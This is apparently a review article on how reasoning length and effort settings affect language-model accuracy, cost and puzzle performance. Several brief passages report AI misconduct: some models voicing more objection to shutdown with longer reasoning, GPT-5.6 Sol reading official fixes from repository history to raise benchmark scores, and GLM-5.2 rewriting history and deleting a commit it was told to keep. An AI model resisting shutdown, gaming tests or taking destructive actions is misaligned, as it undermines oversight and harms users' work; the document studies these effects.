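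Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions needed longer thinking, but that right answers to any one question were typically shorter than wrong ones. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), accuracy on a given problem rose with thinking length, then fell. These results don't prove that length causes errors, since an attempt that starts badly may become long because the model keeps backtracking.

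The experimenter has to set the reasoning length to measure how it affects accuracy. The same model answers the same questions at several assigned lengths, and the analysis compares results by assigned length, regardless of how much the model wrote. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) analyzed its experiment by both assigned length and the number of steps written. In one condition, longer reasoning seemed to help when measured by steps written, but assigning a longer length lowered accuracy. Confounding can therefore hide the harm from longer reasoning as well as exaggerate it.

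In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), longer reasoning seems to have had little effect on accuracy. On a test of choices made partway through long tasks, two GPT-5.6 models reasoned longest on the questions they most often got wrong. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed accuracy by −0.2 points for one model and +2.2 for the other.

### Making a model stop or continue

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, controlled length directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model, which took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They then used a method called budget forcing:

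- To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking stage, and the model has to answer with what it has.
- To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker when the model tries to stop and usually adds the word "Wait", after which the model continues.

In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to finish. After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and answers three.

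Blocking the marker that ends the model's reasoning raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, a gain of two problems out of 30, at an average of about 7,300 thinking tokens. Accuracy levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. With two forced continuations, the model solved one more problem when "Wait" was added than with "Hmm" or no added word, which is weak evidence about which word works best.

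A test of the same model also shows that the length of freely written answers can be misleading. Muennighoff and colleagues let the model answer freely and resampled until every answer fell below a limit. The tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, took an average of 655 tries. In this test, accuracy fell as the limit rose. They suggest that short answers tend to be those where the model was on the right track from the start.

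*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) attributes the early gains from adding "Wait" to more varied answers instead of better reasoning. It finds that accuracy then declines as thinking continues, and recommends spending the tokens on several reasoning chains and a vote on their answers. Its experiments cover only mid-sized models.

### Tokens written after the answer

A model can waste tokens even when its answer is correct. Xingyu Chen, Jiahao Xu and colleagues studied this in a 2024 paper with "2+3=?" in its title. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models' answers to trivial problems could be tens or hundreds of times longer than those of ordinary models, with marginal gains.

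Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, measured overthinking in six open models. They cut each chain of thought about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. They found the earliest point with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3 percent of the thinking tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9 points lower than at that point.

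| Benchmark | Tokens after the best point | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

The largest waste was on MATH-500, where it did the least damage. Most late steps left accuracy unchanged.

However, choosing the best point in hindsight inflates the losses. Suppose a chain's true accuracy is 50 percent at every point. With 16 answers at each of 32 points, the best point will score about 75 percent by luck, and accuracy will seem to have fallen by 25 percentage points by the end. The bias is smaller where the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so it may explain part of the difference between GPQA and MATH-500.

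Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish verbose overthinking, where the model reaches the right answer and keeps writing without changing it, from harmful overthinking, where it reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one. They studied mainly models that reason about images. Stopping each chain at its first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percent on average, but this requires already knowing the right answers. Practical early-stopping methods cut verbose overthinking by up to half but did not reduce harmful overthinking.

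Some of these first right answers must be luck. A model that guessed at random among four options ten separate times would be right at least once 94 percent of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, yet the rate of harmful overthinking was 24 percent on open questions and 11 percent on multiple-choice ones. Guessing is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, though the open questions may have differed in other ways.

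### Tasks on which longer reasoning does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks where models become less accurate as they reason longer. In controlled runs, they told each model how much to reason. In natural runs, they sampled five answers per question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest.

In the simplest task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and must say how many fruits there are. In another, it estimates a student's grade from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. In a third, it solves logic puzzles by using clues to work out, for example, where the designer sits.

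| Task | Controlled length | Natural length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant math | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%, o3 was stable | Opus 4 fell similarly, R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%, o3 improved | Opus 4 fell less, R1 was stable |
| Predicting grades | Errors grew for Opus 4 and some others | Mostly flat or unclear |
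| Logic puzzles | Opus 4 rose, fell and recovered | Opus 4, o3 and R1 all fell |

R1's fall from 70 to 30 percent is the most dramatic drop, but it is the weakest evidence that longer reasoning does harm. It appeared only in the natural runs, where confusion may have made the answers long. Opus 4's decline in the controlled runs, measured on 2,500 questions of each kind, is better evidence, although the instructions to think more also changed the prompt.

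In its chains of thought, Opus 4 kept returning to the irrelevant details, as if it had to use everything in the prompt, which may explain its errors. Study hours were by far the best predictor of grades, but as the model reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on them and more on sleep and stress. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this. When a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, models often applied the puzzle's complicated solution.

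Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would mind being switched off. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that expressed no objection fell from 60 to 47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 72 to 76 percent for o3. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or unclear. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks did not fall with longer reasoning, so these failures depend on particular kinds of question, which the researchers designed to expose them.

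### Differences between tasks and between runs

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, compared nine models on eight kinds of task, including contest math, science questions, scheduling, route planning and mazes. Models trained to reason did better on every kind of task, but the gains varied widely. On scheduling, they wrote more as the problems got harder and mostly kept their accuracy. On route planning, their token use leveled off while accuracy fell quickly. This pattern later became part of a dispute over large puzzles. All the reasoning models did worst on the chemistry and biology questions in GPQA, despite spending more tokens on them.

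Using more tokens did not give one model a large advantage over another. On AIME 2025, R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores were within about three points of each other.

Token use also varied between runs of the same model on the same question, even when every answer was right. A developer therefore can't predict the cost of a request from the question alone, and can learn little about whether extra length helped by comparing one long run with one short run.

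Thinking also has mixed effects on factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy on the fact-recall test SimpleQA from 20.1 to 41.4 percent and cut its rate of false answers from 24.5 to 14.9 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 12.6 to 22.4 percent, but false answers rose from 29.1 to 48.1 percent. Accuracy and false answers can both rise if the model declines fewer questions.

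### Effort as a setting

Since extra reasoning helps on some requests but not others, companies let customers choose how much a model does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, accepted a limit on thinking tokens, while OpenAI's reasoning models offered low, medium and high effort. GPT-5, released that August, added a router to ChatGPT that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model.

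By July 2026, developers had much finer-grained options. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna, each with five or six effort settings, as Raschka (2026) describes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. That gave developers more than 15 combinations.

Asking for a length in the prompt does not reliably control how long a model reasons. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their model could not reliably count its tokens. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps.

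Developers therefore enforce budgets from outside or train models to follow them. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, describe several methods:

- Qwen3's software interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out.
- OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort word in its system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request.
- DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 with different length penalties and context windows, then distilled them into one model.
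- Moonshot AI penalized Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget set for each problem.
- Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a number for effort during reinforcement learning and charged it for each token.

A charge per token works roughly like this:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − cost × tokens

Suppose 10,000 more tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 60 to 70 percent, which would add 0.1 to the expected reward. If the penalty at low effort is 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the extra tokens subtract 0.2 and training discourages them. If the penalty at high effort is 0.002, they subtract only 0.02 and training encourages them. The model receives the effort label or number as input, so it learns to write different amounts for different settings. But the training optimizes average reward over many problems, so it does not guarantee that high effort will solve every problem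 that low effort solves.

### Tasks that higher effort loses

Sun and colleagues tested effort settings in October 2026 with eight models on contest math, science questions, command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro). Higher effort usually raised the average score. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna went from 49.4 percent at low effort to 70.8 percent at xhigh, the highest setting tested. But all eight models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. At xhigh, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks it had failed at high but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

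Random variation could produce these losses. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving a task at either setting, it will solve the task at the lower setting and fail at the higher one in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent of comparisons. Among 89 such tasks, about 14 would seem lost and about 14 gained even if effort had no effect. If each of Sol's 13 changed results was equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58 percent of the time.

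Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task only once per setting, which they acknowledge is a problem. They also examined another benchmark with four runs per setting and counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. They still found losses, but at rates comparable to chance. Reliably detecting that a higher setting lowers the success rate on one particular task from 80 to 60 percent would take about 80 runs at each setting.

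Some individual failures have a visible cause. At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 was so thorough in removing secrets from a code repository that it rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to preserve. Its run at lower effort passed. Extra work can do damage in this way, but one run isn't enough to tell how often it does.

The higher costs are much clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sol's average cost on such SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, partly because it made about twice as many model calls and reread its growing history each time. Switching reasoning off could also raise costs. In one comparison, Luna cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and needed 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

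Effort also changed how the models approached tasks. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment contained the official repairs in the code's history, and Sol read them on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at xhigh. Its score rose from 61.4 to 77.3 percent between those settings. With the history removed and internet access restricted, it scored 59.1 percent at both. Much of the apparent benefit of high effort therefore probably came from reading the official repairs, though a test of only 44 tasks could have missed a modest real gain.

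Other test results from late 2026 also need careful interpretation. In *LOLPlay* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 36 tasks in a real-time video game at low effort and six at high effort. The delay from longer thinking could plausibly hurt performance in a real-time game, but a difference of three tasks is too small to show that it did. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), the model scored the same at all five effort levels because it was already earning full marks on the parts it could improve.

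*CaveBench* (2026), which tests whether models can work out physical mechanisms from images, shows a clearer decline. On the same 200 questions, Google's Gemini fell from 15.5 percent at low effort to 8.0 percent at high, while OpenAI's Sol rose from 59.5 to 74.0 percent. Gemini's drop, 15 fewer correct answers, is harder to attribute to chance.

### Whether to stop, continue or check

A system can set how much reasoning to use before it starts a task or after some of the work is done. Setting it beforehand has been difficult. When Sun and colleagues had models choose their own effort level from a task's description, the choices were not consistently better than random ones.

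A simple rule worked better: start at the lowest effort, and retry at the highest if an outside check finds the answer wrong. On Terminal-Bench, this raised Sol's success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 percent, compared with always using its highest setting, and cost 17.4 percent less. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt. The benchmark with repeated runs separates the two for Sol:

| First attempt, then retry after a failure | Solved | Average cost |
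|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Starting at low effort cut the cost by more than a third and lowered the score by about three points. The rule depends on a reliable way to check answers, which many real tasks lack.

Guan and colleagues compared the best possible results of three strategies: choosing between no reasoning and full reasoning for each question, setting a token limit for each question, and deciding during each chain when to stop. The third necessarily did best, because it includes every choice available in the other two. The published methods they tested fell short of the best possible result for each strategy. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) suggests concentrating on questions a model solves only some of the time, because reasoning length made little difference on easy questions or ones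 the model could not solve.

Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, studied what to do after a first answer. Their system could accept it, have the model continue and revise it, or have the model run specific checks and change the answer only if a check failed. A small trained model decided when checking was likely to help. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens | Right answers made wrong |
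|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 | 0% |
| Always continue | 72.0% | 8,007 | 3.6% |
| Always check | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Check selectively | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| Accept, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 | 0% |

Selective checking turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones than checking everything. But giving the first attempt a larger token budget did about as well with 28 percent fewer tokens, because many of the original failures were answers cut off at the token limit. Dip and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting the first budget before adding a second stage. Simple signals, such as whether the first attempt ran out of tokens, worked almost as well as the trained model for deciding what to check.

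On GSM8K, only 38 of 1,319 first attempts ran out of tokens. Checking raised accuracy on those 38 from 15.8 to 52.6 percent, but lowered it from 95.7 to 94.6 percent on the rest. On CommonsenseQA, checking every answer changed 5.9 percent of them from right to wrong and only about 1.8 percent from wrong to right, so accuracy fell from 76.5 to 72.3 percent.

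## The dispute over collapse on harder puzzles, from June 2025

By the spring of 2025, reasoning models were beating ordinary language models on most math and programming benchmarks. But Microsoft's study had found that on route planning, their token use leveled off while their accuracy fell. A benchmark of mixed questions can't show clearly what happens as one kind of problem gets larger, so *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, used puzzles that could be enlarged one piece at a time. Accuracy fell to zero past a certain size, and near that size the models started to reason less, even though most of their token allowance was unused.

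### Apple's four puzzles

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
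| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks into a given order | roughly proportional to n |

The prompt gave the rules, and the model had to list every move. A simulator ran the moves, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. They analyzed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

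The results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens, partly because the reasoning models often kept going after finding a solution. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds scored near zero, even with many attempts.

The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer as accuracy approached zero. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude. The first wrong move typically came around move 100 in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, and as early as move 4 in River Crossing with three pairs. Giving the models a solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

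### What the critics got right

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus. One objection was that the answers were too long to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which is over the limit. Apple's revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks.

But the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and the eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models abbreviate long answers before they have to, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Abbreviation can't explain why the first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

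Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output limits caused the collapse by having Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only a few moves per request, continuing each time from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently on towers of about eight disks or more. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no truncated answers and a similar limit of roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1. Output limits therefore explain the failures on the largest towers but not why the collapse began at smaller ones.

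Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. Apple had used a boat for three people with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible, and had counted every answer as a failure. The revised paper drops these cases, and Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs onward anyway.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions. Gemini had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs, so that failure was not common to all reasoning models. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This version takes 197 crossings but is easy, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back without anyone being separated from their own agent. The hardest version had only five pairs, with a boat for three, and is only just solvable, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

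Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the list of moves. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm accuracy figure. They evidently knew the method, which is unsurprising because the puzzle is a standard exercise that was probably in their training data. Shojaee and colleagues answer that writing a program is little evidence that a model can carry out the steps itself, just as using software to solve integrals is little evidence that a student understands calculus. Asking for the program is the better way to get the puzzle solved, but asking for the full list of moves is still a fair test of how long a model can follow a procedure without a mistake.

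Apple's experiment with supplied algorithms points to the same weakness in execution, at least for Tower of Hanoi. The Checker Jumping test is weaker evidence because the supplied algorithm was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to work out which moves to make.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves an n-disk tower with probability

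p^(2^n − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 4% |

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. If each move has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, the chance of solving the whole puzzle falls from 77 percent with eight disks to under 2 percent with 12. On a chart of success against number of disks, this would look like a collapse, even though accuracy per move stays the same.

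To test whether random sampling caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues had R1 pick the most probable token every time. It then failed every eight-disk puzzle, whereas it had solved 18.2 percent with ordinary sampling. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not an accumulation of errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

However, a constant error rate fits Apple's results only loosely. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which implies an error rate well below 1 percent per move, but a first error around move 100 with ten disks suggests a rate of about 1 percent.

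Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different curve. They had two Gemini 2.5 models and R1 list the first c moves for a tower of ten disks, and gave them a rule that determines which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew. They suggest that small inaccuracies in attention build up over the text and cause a wrong token only when they pass a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable parameters, and for one value of the second it simplifies to

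accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where r is a noise rate. With r = 0.0001, for example:

| Moves | Threshold formula | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

The threshold formula gives a long stretch of near-perfect accuracy and then a steep fall, which is closer to what Apple saw. It fitted most of Raju and Netrapalli's eight tasks well, while the formula for independent errors did not. They take this as evidence that accumulated noise, not a failure of reasoning, causes the collapse. That is plausible, since the prompt left the models nothing to work out, but a good fit alone can't establish the cause.

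Neither formula explains why the models reasoned less on larger puzzles. A model that makes occasional mistakes should still write more when there are more moves to work through. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also saw tokens per request fall on towers that Gemini could not solve, and suggest that it implicitly recognized them as too hard. Lawsen attributes the decline to models avoiding long answers. Both explanations are guesses based on the output. Whatever the cause, a larger token budget does not help a model that stops well before using up its current budget.

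### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They split the task into single moves. In each call, they gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. They left out the rest of the history, so earlier text could not confuse the model.

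For every move, the system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more often wrong. If all the errors at a step go to a single wrong answer, which is the worst case, a required lead of k votes gives

P(step correct) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each answer has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, using a single answer per move would almost certainly fail to complete the task. Requiring a lead of two votes would succeed about 35 percent of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so doubling the length of the task slightly more than doubles the compute. With a lead of three, the task takes at least 3.1 million model calls. The calls for one move can run in parallel, but the moves must be made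 in order.

The formula assumes that errors in repeated answers to the same step are independent, and this mostly held. In two trial runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. But one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had usually given the same wrong answer on any step, voting would have selected that answer and ruined the solution.

This result shows that a weaker model than the models Apple tested can execute the procedure reliably when software tracks the position and corrects errors at every move. It doesn't show that the model could find the procedure, because Meyerson and colleagues put it in the prompt. Gemini may have failed when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split up the task because their prompts, like Apple's standard ones, gave only the rules. They also didn't use voting to choose each move.

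### Success and length as problems grow

In September 2026, Laber and colleagues, whose addition test showed success falling exponentially as lists got longer, also tested their five R1-distilled models on three other simple tasks: checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. They used sizes from 2 to 500 items, with 100 examples of each size.

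The decline was roughly exponential on these tasks too. On addition, doubling the number of parameters let a model handle lists about 1.6 times as long at the same success rate. These curves are smooth because each extra item adds about the same amount of work, whereas each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi doubles it.

The number of tokens in correct answers grew as a power of problem size. On the lookup task, doubling the list made correct answers 43 to 48 percent longer. Laber and colleagues left wrong answers out of this measurement, so it doesn't show whether models also cut their reasoning short on problems they fail. They tested only one model family and did not include Tower of Hanoi.

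Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, models AI agents on software and research tasks with a constant error rate. He measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person and assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Tasks that it completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as the half-life, since 0.8³ ≈ 0.5, and those it completes 99 percent of the time should be about one seventieth as long.

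The evaluator METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds 50 percent of the time on tasks 59 minutes long and 80 percent of the time on tasks 15 minutes long, where Ord's model predicts 19 minutes. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) finds that the task length for 80 percent success is a quarter to a sixth of the length for 50 percent, so success declines more gradually than a constant failure rate predicts.

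In 2026 Ord changed his view and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data can't settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even when the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the rest. It completes 45 percent of one-hour tasks and 36 percent of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant rate that matched the one-hour result would predict success on only 20 percent of two-hour tasks.

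Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open reasoning models worked on the same problem at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Much of the effect seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt. If this also happens in Tower of Hanoi, it would help explain why the models Apple tested made errors earlier than their near-perfect results on small towers would suggest.

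### What carries over to the models of late 2026

Apple's experiments covered models from early 2025, and none of these puzzle studies tested GPT-6 Astra or its successors. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to doing so. It extended the approach to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, and still reported limits as puzzles grew.

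The idea of a fundamental barrier to reasoning has become hard to defend. GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath and long-standing open problems required far more than following a known procedure. Failing to produce a long list of disk moves evidently did not predict how far reasoning models would get in mathematics.

For any model, cutting the error rate per move tenfold allows ten times as many moves with the same chance of success, but that adds only about three disks. A much better model could therefore still show a sharp collapse on the same chart, just a few disks later. Writing out the 20-disk solution would take about 10 million tokens, and in practice a model that can run code has no reason to write out each move itself.

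Most real tasks also differ from these puzzles because an agent can notice and fix its mistakes, whereas Apple's simulator rejected an answer at its first illegal move. How far an agent gets therefore depends on both how often it makes mistakes and how often it catches them.

The finding that models reasoned less on larger puzzles is harder to generalize to new models, because nobody has established its cause. Training with longer token budgets or different length penalties could remove the effect or make it worse. Developers can check for it in a new model by repeating Apple's measurement, plotting thinking tokens against puzzle size past the point where accuracy starts to fall.

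## Parallel reasoning modes and tasks with no automatic check, from 2025

At the start of 2025, researchers sampled many answers mainly on problems where software could compare or test the results. Most customers got a single chain of thought, and those who wanted a better answer waited for a longer chain. Over the following year, Google, xAI and OpenAI sold modes that run several lines of reasoning at once and return one answer, even when no vote or test is possible.

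### The wait for the longest chain

A user of a parallel reasoning mode pays for every chain but waits only for the longest one. When Zheng and colleagues ran 64 chains on each contest problem with a small Qwen3 model, the longest chain averaged about 31,600 tokens, and all 64 together totaled 946,000, about 30 times as many.

The typical chain had only about 14,800 tokens, so the user waits about twice as long as for a typical single answer, while the system does 64 times the computation. The extra wait comes from a few chains that finish well after most of the others.

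### The 2025 Olympiad and the modes on sale

Parallel reasoning became prominent with the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. A year earlier, AlphaProof had written its proofs in a formal language and needed two to three days for each problem it solved. The 2025 models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's two 4.5-hour sessions.

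Google said Deep Think explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before answering. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute for its result. Neither company published its model's score with a single chain of reasoning, so the medals don't show how much the parallel attempts helped.

The companies disclosed little about the modes they sold:

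| Mode | What its maker said about the method | Monthly plan at launch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 pro mode, December 2024 | It uses more compute to think harder | $200 |
| xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, July 2025 | Several agents work on the problem at once and compare results | $300 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | It generates many ideas in parallel, then revises or combines them | $250 |
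| OpenAI's GPT-5 pro, August 2025 | It uses parallel test-time compute | $200 |

Google sold a faster version of Deep Think than the one that won gold, and rated it at bronze level on the same Olympiad problems. Developers who paid by the token could see the extra cost more directly, since OpenAI charged them $600 per million output tokens for o1-pro, ten times its price for o1.

GPT-5.6 Ultra, from July 2026, uses parallel work mainly for speed. According to Raschka, it works at a similar effort level to the Max setting but splits the work among four subagents, so its scores should be similar. This can cut the wait to a quarter at best. If a quarter of the work must be done in sequence, the wait falls only to 0.25 + 0.75/4, or about 44 percent of the original.

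### Combining answers that software can't compare

Software can count matching numerical answers, but two good proofs or essays almost never match word for word, so a model has to read the attempts. It can pick one, merge several into a new answer, or merge them in small groups and repeat the process with the merged answers.

*The Majority is not always right* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters to merge solutions. On four datasets, the model beat both majority voting and selection by reward models with 72 billion parameters, and it still did best when the solutions came from a stronger model. The gains over voting were largest when few of the solutions agreed. Merging also used fewer tokens than drawing more samples for a larger vote.

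Wen and colleagues' method, in which reviewers look for the points where 25 solutions diverge, needed no special training. They also tested whether weak models could review solutions from a mixed group of models. For each AIME 2024 problem, they built pools of 25 solutions drawn equally from four models, so that only about 23 percent of the solutions were correct.

| Reviewer | Its own single attempts | Reviewing its own solutions | Reviewing the mixed pool |
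|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.3% | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | 23.2% | 62.4% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 5.1% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
| Granite-4-H-Small | 0.1% | 7.5% | 67.5% |

Granite solved almost nothing alone but gave the right answer two times out of three when a fraction of the solutions it was shown were correct. An ordinary vote might have done nearly as well, however, because GPT-OSS's correct solutions all end in the same number, while the weaker models' wrong answers could be scattered over many. Wen and colleagues' stand-in for a majority vote counts a problem as solved only if more than half of the answers are correct, but in a real vote the correct answer can win with far fewer if it is the most common.

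The benefit also depends on the task. When GPT-OSS reviewed its own solutions, its score rose by almost 14 points on AIME but only from 79.3 to 81.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic fields.

Another method, from *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025), merges the chains as the model writes its answer. The chains run separately until the reasoning is finished. Then, for each token of the answer, the software averages the model's raw scores for every possible next token across the chains and adds the same token to all of them. Suppose only two words are possible, and the odds for the first are 9 to 1 in one chain and even in another. Averaging the scores gives odds of 3 to 1, the square root of 9 × 1. This method produces one coherent text without needing a judge to choose among finished ones.

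### Can merging fix a pool with no right answer?

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that merging is limited by coverage, the share of problems on which at least one attempt is right. In its experiments, the model could not build a correct solution out of incorrect ones. Training can lower this limit by making the attempts too alike. To counter this, the paper trains one model both to generate attempts and to merge them. While generating, the model gets a reward if any of its k attempts is right, which encourages variety. While merging, it gets a reward only if its single final answer is right.

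Some of Wen and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. On AIME 2025, Granite solved none of the 30 problems in 25 single attempts at each. After reviewing those attempts, it answered 8.9 percent correctly. But a review is also a new attempt, with a different prompt that tells the model to check each step and rework the difficult ones. That prompt might have helped Granite even without the failed solutions, and the experiment didn't test this.

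### Merging in rounds

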